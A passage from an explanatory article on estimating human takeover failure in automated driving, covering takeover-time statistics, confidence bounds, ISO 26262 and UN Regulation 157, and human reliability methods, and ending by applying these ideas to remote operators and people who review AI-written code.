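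Experimenters often give the time budget as the time until the car would reach the obstacle, which includes the time the driver needs for the manoeuvre. Gold's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, defines it this way. Suppose the budget is 7 seconds and the car is travelling at 120 km/h. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes about 69 metres, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If braking is the driver's only option, she has to start within 4.9 seconds. In the formula above, *B* has to be this shorter time.

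### A worked example

Suppose an experiment reports a mean takeover time of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. To estimate how many drivers took longer than 7 or 10 seconds, an analyst also has to assume a shape for the distribution.

Because takeover times are usually skewed, a common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows the ordinary bell curve. The analyst first converts the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* to the logarithmic scale:

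σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1.25) = 0.2231, so σ = 0.4724

μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2 = 1.0986 − 0.1116 = 0.9870

She then works out how many standard deviations the 10-second limit lies above the average on that scale:

*z* = (ln 10 − μ)/σ = (2.3026 − 0.9870)/0.4724 = 2.78

In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie more than 2.78 standard deviations above the mean. The same calculation for 7 seconds gives *z* = 2.03 and a share of 2.1%. The table below repeats the calculation under other assumptions, always with a mean of 3 seconds among the drivers who respond.

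| Assumption | Later than 7 s | Later than 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, standard deviation 1.5 s | 2.1% | 0.27% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 2 s | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 1.5 s, and 1% of drivers never respond | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1.5 s | 0.4% | 0.00015% |

Raising the standard deviation by a third doubles the share of drivers who take longer than 7 seconds and quadruples the share who take longer than 10. The longer the time limit, the more the estimated share of late drivers depends on the spread, which small experiments measure poorly. The estimate depends even more on the assumed shape of the distribution. With the same mean and standard deviation, a normal distribution gives 1 driver in 650,000 missing the 10-second limit, while a lognormal gives about 1 in 370.

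The third row assumes that 1% of drivers never respond, for example because they are unconscious. The probability of failure is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0027, or about 1.3%. Nearly four-fifths of it comes from the drivers who never respond, and more notice would not help them. Extending the budget from 10 to 15 seconds would cut the share of other drivers who respond too late from 0.27% to about 0.01%, but the total would fall only from 1.3% to 1.0%. Under these assumptions, a carmaker would gain more from detecting unresponsive drivers than from warning everyone earlier.

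The example is invented, but its spread is realistic. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median takeover time, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median. A lognormal distribution with that ratio has a standard deviation of about half its mean, as in the first row. This supports the middle of the curve but provides little evidence about the slowest 1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that a lognormal distribution fitted their data better than a normal distribution did, but those data were group averages, so the result doesn't establish the shape for individual drivers.

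The slowest drivers may also belong on a different curve, since a driver who has fallen asleep is in a different state from one who is reading a magazine. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual takeover times could be much longer than the means, and describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

### When the trial ends before the driver acts

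Analysts can keep censored observations by using a survival curve, the standard tool for such data. The curve gives the share of drivers who have not yet responded at each moment after the request. Its value at the end of the time budget is the first term in the probability of failure.

The usual method is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. The researcher goes through the response times in order and, at each one, multiplies the curve's previous value by the share of drivers still under observation who did not respond at that time. A driver whose trial ends without a response counts until then and drops out afterward. In this invented example, trials stopped after 5 seconds for five drivers and after 10 seconds for five others.

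| Time | Drivers still under observation | What happens | Share who have not responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 10 | 2 respond | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 3 s | 8 | 2 respond | 0.80 × 6/8 = 0.60 |
| 4 s | 6 | 2 respond | 0.60 × 4/6 = 0.40 |
| 5 s | 4 | 2 trials end | 0.40 |
| 7 s | 2 | 1 responds | 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20 |
| 10 s | 1 | 1 trial ends | 0.20 |

Leaving out the three censored drivers puts the share who took longer than 5 seconds at 1 in 7, or 14%, while the survival curve, which includes them, gives 40%.

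When all the trials stop at the same moment, the curve stops there too, so a curve that ends at 10 seconds gives no information about what would have happened at 12. In Zeeb and colleagues' 2016 experiment, 37% of drivers let the 4 seconds run out. That percentage is a point on such a curve, and it is more useful to a safety analyst than any average of the other 63%. To estimate the curve beyond 4 seconds, the researcher can fit a lognormal distribution to responders and censored drivers together, but those estimates depend on the assumed shape.

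The calculation also assumes that the drivers whose trials ended at 5 seconds would have gone on to behave like those still under observation. This is doubtful here because, if they knew they had only 5 seconds, they were probably in more of a hurry than the other drivers.

This is the general difficulty with moving takeover times from one time budget to another. Drivers take longer when they have longer, so a new budget changes the curve as well as the point at which the analyst reads it. In the experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, the means were 1.14 seconds with 3-second budgets and 3.04 seconds with 7-second ones. Assuming a lognormal with a standard deviation of half the mean, the shares of late drivers would be:

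| | Limit of 3 s | Limit of 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Times measured with a 3 s budget | 1.1% | 0.002% |
| Times measured with a 7 s budget | 42% | 2.3% |

Only the top left and bottom right figures compare drivers with the deadline they actually had. An analyst who used the 7-second data to judge a 3-second warning would expect 42% of drivers to be late instead of 1%. Using the 3-second data to judge a 7-second warning is the dangerous mistake, because the analyst would expect only 0.002% of drivers to be late instead of 2%.

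The error would usually be smaller than this, because experiments that vary only the time budget find a weaker effect, but it would go in the same direction. The safest course is to measure takeover times with the budget the car will actually give the driver.

### What twenty successes prove

An analyst can avoid assumptions about the shape of the curve by counting failures directly. The trouble is the number of drivers this takes.

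Suppose every driver in a test succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent drivers all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The analyst looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and takes this as an upper bound with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With 20 drivers, the bound is 13.9%. For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

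| Successes, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In the Gothenburg road study, for example, every participant switched off the automation within 10 seconds. With 30 participants, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Counting all 120 takeovers would lower that upper limit to 2.5%, but only if repeated takeovers by the same person were independent.

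Even 3,000 trials might not be enough. A single failure raises the number needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. If the true failure rate for a car's drivers is 1 in 1,000 takeovers, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is only 5%. The true rate would have to be 1 in 10,000 for that chance to reach about 75%.

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the driving situation arises, and how well people can control it. The last rating is called the controllability class.

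| Class | Share of people who can usually avoid harm | Successes needed to prove it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 out of 299 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | 29 out of 29 |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% | None |

C0 is for hazards that are controllable in general. The class affects how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop the system. For a hazard that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C, and C3 to level D, which is the most demanding. A manufacturer therefore saves money if it can show that drivers will cope with the hazard.

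The *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), published in 2009 by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, came out of the RESPONSE 3 research project. The code gives three ways to obtain final proof of controllability: a panel of experts, a test with naive subjects, or a recommendation from the development team. The industry's 20-person rule comes from the test with naive subjects, who have no special knowledge of the system. If all 20 meet the pass criterion, the result counts as evidence for C2 under ISO 26262 because it demonstrates 85% controllability with 95% confidence.

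The arithmetic is right, but 85% is less than the 90% that defines C2, and reaching 90% would have taken nine more drivers. Under the standard, the test is in effect a sanity check on an engineering judgement. For C1, the standard says that a test may not be feasible because of the number of people required. A good design can also fail under this rule, since a car that 99% of drivers can control has an 18% chance of at least one failure among 20 drivers.

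ACEA's code covers only systems that leave responsibility with the driver at all times, which excludes Level 3. The *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), from the carmakers' research body EUCAR, extends the approach to automated driving. It came out of L3Pilot, a project in which more than 750 users tested 70 vehicles in seven countries. This is a large study for the field, but even if 750 people had each faced one emergency takeover and succeeded, the upper bound on the probability of failure would still be 0.4%. Gold argues that traditional controllability testing is probably insufficient and impractical for highly automated cars because it would take so many studies.

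### Time-reliability curves from nuclear power

Analysts of nuclear power stations have dealt with a similar question since the 1980s. After an alarm, a control room crew has a limited time to work out what is wrong and act before the reactor suffers damage. Analysts estimate the chance of failure from a time-reliability curve, a survival curve that gives the probability that the crew has not yet responded correctly after a given time.

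The best-known curve belongs to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. It gives these basic values for failing to diagnose a single abnormal event:

| Time available | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
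| About a day | 0.00001 |

These numbers come largely from expert judgement. A later approach, HCR/ORE, relies more on measurement. Its first half, the Human Cognitive Reliability model, set the curve according to whether a crew was working from practised skill, from rules or from general knowledge. In the Operator Reliability Experiments, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, then timed crews in simulators, and the results did not bear out these categories. The revised method uses a lognormal:

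P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ[ln(*T*<sub>w</sub>/*T*<sub>½</sub>)/σ]

*T*<sub>w</sub> is the time available, *T*<sub>½</sub> is the median response time, σ is the spread on the logarithmic scale, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 10 seconds available, a median of 2.68 seconds and a σ of 0.472, the probability of failure is 0.27%. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, because a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds has that median and σ.

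The two curves differ most in their tails. On the THERP curve, the first tenfold reductions in the probability of failure take 10 minutes each, the next takes half an hour and the last nearly a day. Extra time presumably helps less and less because the remaining failures have causes that time doesn't fix, such as a crew that is sure of the wrong diagnosis. A lognormal with a modest spread falls much faster, so analysts who use HCR/ORE estimate some of those causes separately and add the chance that the crew carries out the right response incorrectly. For drivers, the 1% who never respond correspond to the separately estimated causes, and the share of timely but wrong responses corresponds to the errors in carrying out the response.

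Traffic analysts can borrow this structure but not the numbers. A control room crew has several trained people with written procedures and minutes to catch each other's mistakes, whereas the woman in the Mercedes was alone and reading a message. The nuclear methods also usually treat the response time and the time available as independent, and the experiments with drivers give good reason to doubt that they are.

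### Crash models and measured failure rates

A regression model can include the time budget as an input. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2017) models takeover time, minimum time to collision, braking and the probability of a crash, using data from 753 takeovers in simulator experiments. The inputs were the time budget, traffic density, the non-driving task, the number of earlier takeovers, the lane and the driver's age.

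The models grew out of Gold's thesis, which used a nominal regression for crashes. With two possible outcomes, this has the form

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

where *p* is the probability of a crash, each *x* is one of the inputs and each *b* is a weight estimated from the data. The result is a probability of failure for a particular situation, which is what a safety analyst wants and what a mean takeover time cannot provide.

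Gold, Happee and Bengler then tested the models on 729 takeovers from five other simulator experiments, mostly by unrelated researchers. They report accurate predictions of takeover time, time to collision and crash probability, and moderate ones of braking. This is a stronger test than most models of human error get. Time budget, traffic density and practice had the most influence, while the non-driving task, the lane and age explained little. (The thesis counts age among the major factors, so its role was less stable than that of the other three.)

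Zhang and colleagues point out that all the experiments used to build the models had the same emergency, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. Applying the crash model to a silent failure or a fading lane marking would therefore be guesswork. The 753 takeovers are also too few to estimate the probability of rare failures. Even if none had ended in a crash, the upper bound on the crash probability would have been 0.4%. A prediction of one crash in 10,000 takeovers would mean extending the fitted curve well past the data.

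Gold's thesis also found that differences between drivers were a major source of variation. If some people are consistently slow, failures will cluster among them. A fleet-wide probability of 1% could mean that every driver fails once in 100 takeovers, or that one driver in 100 nearly always fails.

Directly measured failure rates are easier to interpret, and some are high. The 28% crash rate on the Gothenburg test track has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 39%. Gold describes a 2013 experiment in which the car asked drivers to start watching the road 6 seconds before an uncertain situation. Two seconds later, it became clear that they had to take over. In more than 20% of cases they did not intervene and the car passed about 20 centimetres from a pedestrian on the motorway, which an analyst counting only collisions would have scored as a success.

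Neither figure applies to a Level 3 driver who gets a clear request with 10 seconds' notice, and recent work has not supplied one that does. Liang and colleagues still describe the link between takeover time, time budget and outcome only qualitatively, and call for a quantitative description. They propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and set the budget to that time plus a buffer. To choose the buffer, the car would also have to predict the slow end of the driver's range, not just the average. If it predicted 3 seconds and the driver's times had the spread in the worked example, a budget of 5 seconds would still be too short about 9% of the time.

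### The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157

The driver in the Mercedes had 10 seconds, a figure that also appears in the main international rule for such cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it.

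If the driver does not respond to a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation), events follow this order:

| Time after the request | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car keeps driving, and its built-in screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving |
| 4 s at the latest | The request becomes more insistent |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre |
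| After that | The car slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |

The car must therefore normally wait at least 10 seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins to stop, though after a severe failure it may begin at once. The regulation does not guarantee the driver 10 seconds before a hazard. If the car detects an unexpected problem, such as roadworks or a load falling off a lorry, it must issue the request immediately, and the problem may be less than 10 seconds away. Until the driver takes over, the car must handle the situation itself, with emergency braking if necessary.

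The car must request a takeover more than 10 seconds before an event it knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, so that it can stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come at least 19 seconds ahead, unless the car slows down while waiting for a response. At 60 km/h, the figure is about 14 seconds.

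A driver who takes 12 seconds therefore doesn't necessarily crash. By then the car is already slowing down, perhaps in its own lane with traffic behind it. For a car that meets the regulation, the 0.27% in the worked example would be the probability that it begins to stop on its own. The probability of harm also depends on how often such a stop causes a collision and how often the car meets something it can neither handle nor detect.

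The regulation also affects what counts as a takeover. During a request, the driver can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel, but only if the car confirms that she is attentive, for instance by detecting that she is looking mainly at the road. She can also override it by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. A takeover time measured in such a car might end when she grips the wheel and looks up, before she deliberately steers or brakes.

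Ten seconds is in line with the research available when the regulation was written. Zhang and colleagues cite two reviews. In a 2017 review of 17 studies, Walch and colleagues concluded that 10 seconds seemed adequate. In an earlier one, Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Studies typically had about 20 participants, too few to show that 999 drivers in 1,000 will respond within 10 seconds, so the car's ability to stop by itself matters more than the exact number of seconds.

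The regulation deals separately with drivers who might never respond. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two indicators such as blinking, eye closure or deliberate movements. If two indicators have not confirmed that she is available within the past 30 seconds, the car must warn her immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver could therefore be asleep for about 45 seconds before the request comes. That is too slow to help if a hazard appears in the meantime, but on a long drive the monitoring should catch many sleeping drivers before they need to take over.

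UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved a broader regulation in June, the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, a period that runs until at least late January 2027.

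## Using the data in a risk estimate for a human backup

A car with a human backup is in danger when the automation fails and the person then fails to recover. The rate at which both happen is

*R* = *λ* × *p*

where *λ* is the number of automation failures per mile and *p* is the human error probability. If the automation fails once every 10,000 miles and drivers fail to recover 1% of the time, there is one unrecovered failure per million miles. Some of these will do no harm, for example because the car drifts onto an empty hard shoulder, so an estimate of crashes needs a third factor for the share that end in one.

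### Counting the same events in both terms

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure, as figures for Waymo's cars in 2019 illustrate.

| What counts as an automation failure | Miles per failure |
|---|---|
| Any switch out of autonomous mode (Phoenix) | 226 at most |
| A disengagement reported to California | 13,182 |
| A disengagement that led to contact in Waymo's simulation (Phoenix) | About 226,000 |

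The California figure comes from Mutzenich and colleagues, who report 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles. The other two figures follow from Waymo's study of 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. They cover the same driving but differ by a factor of a thousand because most switches out of autonomous mode did not prevent a collision.

On the Gothenburg test track, 28% of drivers crashed. That share applies to failures that end in a crash unless the driver acts, so an analyst would have to combine it with a rate for failures of that kind. If she instead multiplied it by the highest of the rates above, she would predict a crash about every 800 miles. Waymo's cars actually had 19 contacts in those 6.1 million miles with a test driver on board, or one every 320,000 miles.

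None of the main data sources supplies both terms well.

| Source | Rate of automation failures | Probability that the human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and test-track experiments | No, because the experimenter decides when the automation fails | Yes, for the conditions tested, unless failures are rare |
| Road studies of ordinary drivers | Roughly, for Level 2 | Rarely, because they record few emergencies |
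| California's disengagement reports | Roughly, but with unnecessary takeovers included and missed ones left out | No |
| California's system failure reports, from 2026 | Partly, because a report requires a takeover | No |
| Simulations of what the car would have done | Yes, if they predict other road users well | Only a wide range (0 to 41% for Waymo) |
| Crash investigations | No | No, but they can explain how a backup failed |

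An analyst therefore has to combine sources, such as a failure rate from test cars in San Francisco with a human error probability from a motorway simulator. This works only if the sources involve similar failures. Most experiments give drivers a takeover request, but a car is unlikely to issue one for an object it hasn't detected, and 61 of Waymo's 110 disengagements in California involved perception problems, such as failing to detect an object correctly.

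Manufacturers have better data on the automation than outsiders do. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system. The methods are meant to minimise the risks from hardware and software faults, performance limitations and insufficient specifications, all of which affect how often the car needs its human backup.

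### Conditions that are hard for both

The multiplication is valid only if *p* is the probability that the driver fails when the automation has just failed. An experiment on a clear, dry motorway may give a different number, because some conditions that make the automation fail also make driving harder. Mutzenich and colleagues list sun glare and heavy rain among the causes companies gave for disengagements. Glare that blinds a camera can also blind the driver. *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) also treats weather, road layout and traffic density as factors that affect both the driver and the automation.

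Suppose the automation still fails once every 10,000 miles, but a tenth of these failures happen in difficult conditions, where drivers fail 20% of the time.

| Conditions | Automation failures per million miles | Drivers who fail | Unrecovered failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Difficult | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| All | 100 | 2.9% | 2.9 |

The result is almost three times the original estimate, and more than two-thirds of the unrecovered failures come from the difficult tenth. Halving the drivers' failure rate in difficult conditions would reduce the total from 2.9 to 1.9, while halving the rate in ordinary conditions would reduce the total only to 2.45.

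The analyst has to weight drivers' failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of the automation's failures, not by its share of the miles. Testing drivers in a representative sample of everyday driving would weight the conditions by miles. If difficult conditions make up only 1% of the miles, drivers' average failure rate would be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%, and she would expect 1.2 unrecovered failures per million miles instead of 2.9.

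The dependence can also work in the driver's favour. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a large model of a dog carried on a car, which software might classify as an animal moving at motorway speed but a person would understand at once. If most failures were like this, drivers would handle them better than an average emergency, and the simple product would overstate the risk. To tell whether the product is too high or too low, the analyst needs to know why the automation fails.

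### More reliable automation and less practised drivers

The human error probability can also change when the automation improves. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that relying on automation may reduce the skills of operators in industrial plants, and *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) applies her point to cars. The driver may also watch the road less, although *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites a test-track study in which countermeasures against distraction helped somewhat.

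If better software cuts failures from one per 10,000 miles to one per 100,000, but the share that drivers fail to recover from rises from 1% to 5%, unrecovered failures fall from 1 per million miles to 0.5. That is a twofold reduction, instead of the tenfold reduction there would have been if drivers had performed as well as before. The improvement would disappear entirely if drivers failed to recover from 10% of failures.

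Nobody has measured how much worse drivers become at taking over after years of near-perfect automation. Banerjee and colleagues found a weak correlation between mileage and response time, but it does not settle the question. The possible harm is limited because drivers can at worst fail every time. If they originally failed in 1% of cases, and the automation became 100 times more reliable, the system would be as safe as before even if drivers then failed in every case.

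### Human reliability analyses of automated driving

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. Many of these methods start with a base rate and adjust it for conditions such as distraction, time pressure or a missing alarm, which analysts call performance shaping factors. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies:

*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × …

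In an invented example, a base error rate of 1%, multiplied by 3 for distraction and by 9 for a missing warning, gives a human error probability of 27%. Multiplying the factors assumes that distraction triples the failure rate whether or not there is a warning. With a base rate of 5%, the same multipliers would give an impossible 135%.

Some analyses just borrow a base rate. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a takeover failure rate of 37.2% from an earlier study, rounded up to 40% to be cautious. The paper compares this rate with instrument landings in aviation, where safety calculations assume the pilot misses 25% of the automation's faults.

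The assumption that drivers fail to recover 40% of the time is taken from elsewhere and hasn't been checked on the drivers and cars in question, but the error it can cause is limited. Even if drivers never recovered, the true rate of unrecovered failures would be 2.5 times the estimate. If the assumption were 1%, the true rate could be 100 times the estimate. A pessimistic assumption is therefore a reasonable way to use poor takeover data, though it means the automation has to provide most of the safety.

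UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator experiment by a group at the University of California, Los Angeles. A Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 35 to 38 mph and then began to tailgate. When the vehicle in front slowed, the driver had to take over. In some drives, once the time to collision fell below 5 seconds, a message told the driver to brake. In others there was no warning. The probability of a collision was 6% with warnings and up to 52% without.

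Dividing 52 by 6 gives a multiplier of almost 9 for a missing warning. But UC Davis reports that the effects of heavy traffic often outweighed the benefits of a warning, so one multiplier is unlikely to fit both busy and quiet roads. The 6% base rate is also uncertain. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, kept 50 of the 72 participants after removing invalid sessions. If the 6% represents 3 collisions among 50 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

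Each participant also experienced four automation failures in one session. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. An owner whose car has worked for months would probably trust the automation more than these participants did by their last drive. If trust makes drivers slower to step in, the experiment's rates of driver failure are too low for such an owner.

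The UCLA group uses the data in a Bayesian network, a model that links conditions such as traffic and warnings to outcomes through conditional probabilities. Correa-Jullian's dissertation, *Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), describes the model as experimentally validated, but the 2026 paper lists constructing and validating the complete network as future work. Both can be true if the experiments tested only part of the network. Even for that part, Correa-Jullian used the same measurements to inform and to validate the modelling choices. This is a weaker check than the one on Gold, Happee and Bengler's crash model, which was tested on how well it predicted the results of five other experiments.

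Other analyses rely more on experts. Liao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*, study Level 3 takeovers using both expert opinion and empirical data. Part of their approach is SLIM, the Success Likelihood Index Method. In its standard form, experts rate how favourable each condition is and how much it matters, and the analyst combines the ratings into an index, *S*. She then converts the index into a probability:

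log *p* = *aS* + *b*

To find *a* and *b*, she needs two situations with known failure probabilities, which takeover experiments could supply. Suppose experts gave the UCLA drives with warnings an index of 80 and the worst drives without warnings an index of 20. The formula would then give a failure probability of 18% for any situation with an index of 50. The experiments set the probabilities only at 20 and 80, so the experts' ratings determine the estimate for any situation in between.

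Liao and colleagues work backwards through their network from the outcome to find which conditions contribute most to errors. This can help a designer decide what to improve first, but it doesn't test whether the probabilities are right. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the predictions with failures they didn't use to build the model.

*Identification of human driver critical behaviors and related reliability evaluation* (He and Söffker) applies a modified version of another method, CREAM, to driving data to score the driver's reliability in real time. A score like this might show that a driver is becoming less reliable, but an analyst couldn't use it as *p* without first knowing how often drivers with each score fail.

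### What transfers to other supervised AI systems

The product formula applies to any AI system with a human backup, but the takeover data may not. How well they transfer depends largely on whether the person gets an alarm, can see the fault, has a known deadline and has practised the corrective action.

| | Level 3 driver after a takeover request | Remote vehicle operator | Reviewer of AI-written software |
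|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Yes | Often | Usually not |
| Visible fault | Usually | Only through cameras and other sensors | Often not, because faulty code can look correct |
| Known deadline | Yes, within seconds | Sometimes, but a safely stopped car can wait | Not one set by the fault |
| Practised corrective action | Braking or steering | Steering remotely or sending instructions | Varies with the fault |

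Remote operation is the closer match. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, tested 32 people who supervised simulated versions of milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim. The ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of another. The operator had either 20 or 60 seconds to take over before a collision. With 60 seconds, nobody was late. With 20 seconds, these shares were late:

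| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 0% | 25% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 25% | 100% |

As in the driving experiments, a warning and more time both helped. Without a warning, the failure rate rose from 0% to 25% for one ferry and by 75 percentage points for three. A multiplier can't represent the one-ferry increase, because any multiple of 0% is still 0%.

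All the percentages are multiples of 25%, so each may rest on as few as four trials. If four out of four operators succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. Timely takeovers were also not always good ones. The network that Cheng and colleagues built from the data gives only a 69% chance that an operator with 60 seconds will take over adequately, with both boats still at a safe distance.

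Cheng and colleagues checked their network with a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how the results changed. Available time had the most influence. The analysis can't establish that the failure rates would hold on a real ferry, which they left for later work to test. Half of the participants were licensed seafarers and half were regular gamers, with no significant difference between the groups. Experience at sea may therefore help little when the task is to steer from a screen with a joystick, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate advantage.

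Researchers disagree about how much to carry over from drivers to remote operators. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) favour adapting human reliability analysis from nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime control rooms for people who supervise fleets of driverless cars. Correa-Jullian's dissertation uses one methodology for driver assistance, Level 3 takeovers and remote operation. Cheng and colleagues also expect their method to benefit other systems in which people and automation work together.

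Mutzenich and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that a remote operator's awareness of the situation differs significantly from a driver's and that the established understanding of automated driving has to change to include it. An operator who suddenly connects to a stopped car has not felt it brake or seen the road behind it.

The case for transfer is mainly about methods, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Correa-Jullian and colleagues themselves write that remote operators' challenges differ substantially from those of drivers on board. An analyst can reasonably borrow the list of conditions to examine and the way of combining them, but should measure the failure probabilities again.

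Remote operation also makes the two terms of the product more dependent on each other. If dirt on a camera causes the automation to fail, the operator may have to use the same camera, while a driver on board can look through the windscreen. One event can also affect many cars at once. After a power cut like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, an operator's response time could depend mostly on how many other cars were waiting for help.

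A programmer who reviews AI-written code before her company uses it gets no takeover request, and the code may run perfectly until a rare input exposes a fault months later. Takeover time has no clear equivalent in her work, because she doesn't know when, or whether, there is something to respond to. Data on drivers who respond to a tone are almost no help in estimating how many faults she will miss. Silent failures in driving are a better comparison, but a driver can at least see an obstacle getting closer.

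A takeover request is useful because it normally comes only when the driver has to act. An AI agent that asks for permission before every action, harmless or harmful, doesn't provide the missing alarm, because the person can't tell from a request that anything is wrong.

Multiplying the two rates still helps to organise the estimate. If 1 in 50 pieces of code contains a serious error and the programmer misses 30% of these errors, 6 in every 1,000 pieces go into use with a serious error. The two rates may again be dependent. A problem that is too obscure for the AI system may also be too obscure for the programmer, and if she finds almost no errors for months, she may read less carefully.

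Her company could measure the 30% directly by planting known errors and counting how many she misses. If she missed 30 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 40%. But frequent planted errors could make her more alert than usual, as frequent failures can do to drivers in a simulator. The planted errors would also have to be as hard to spot as the AI system's own.
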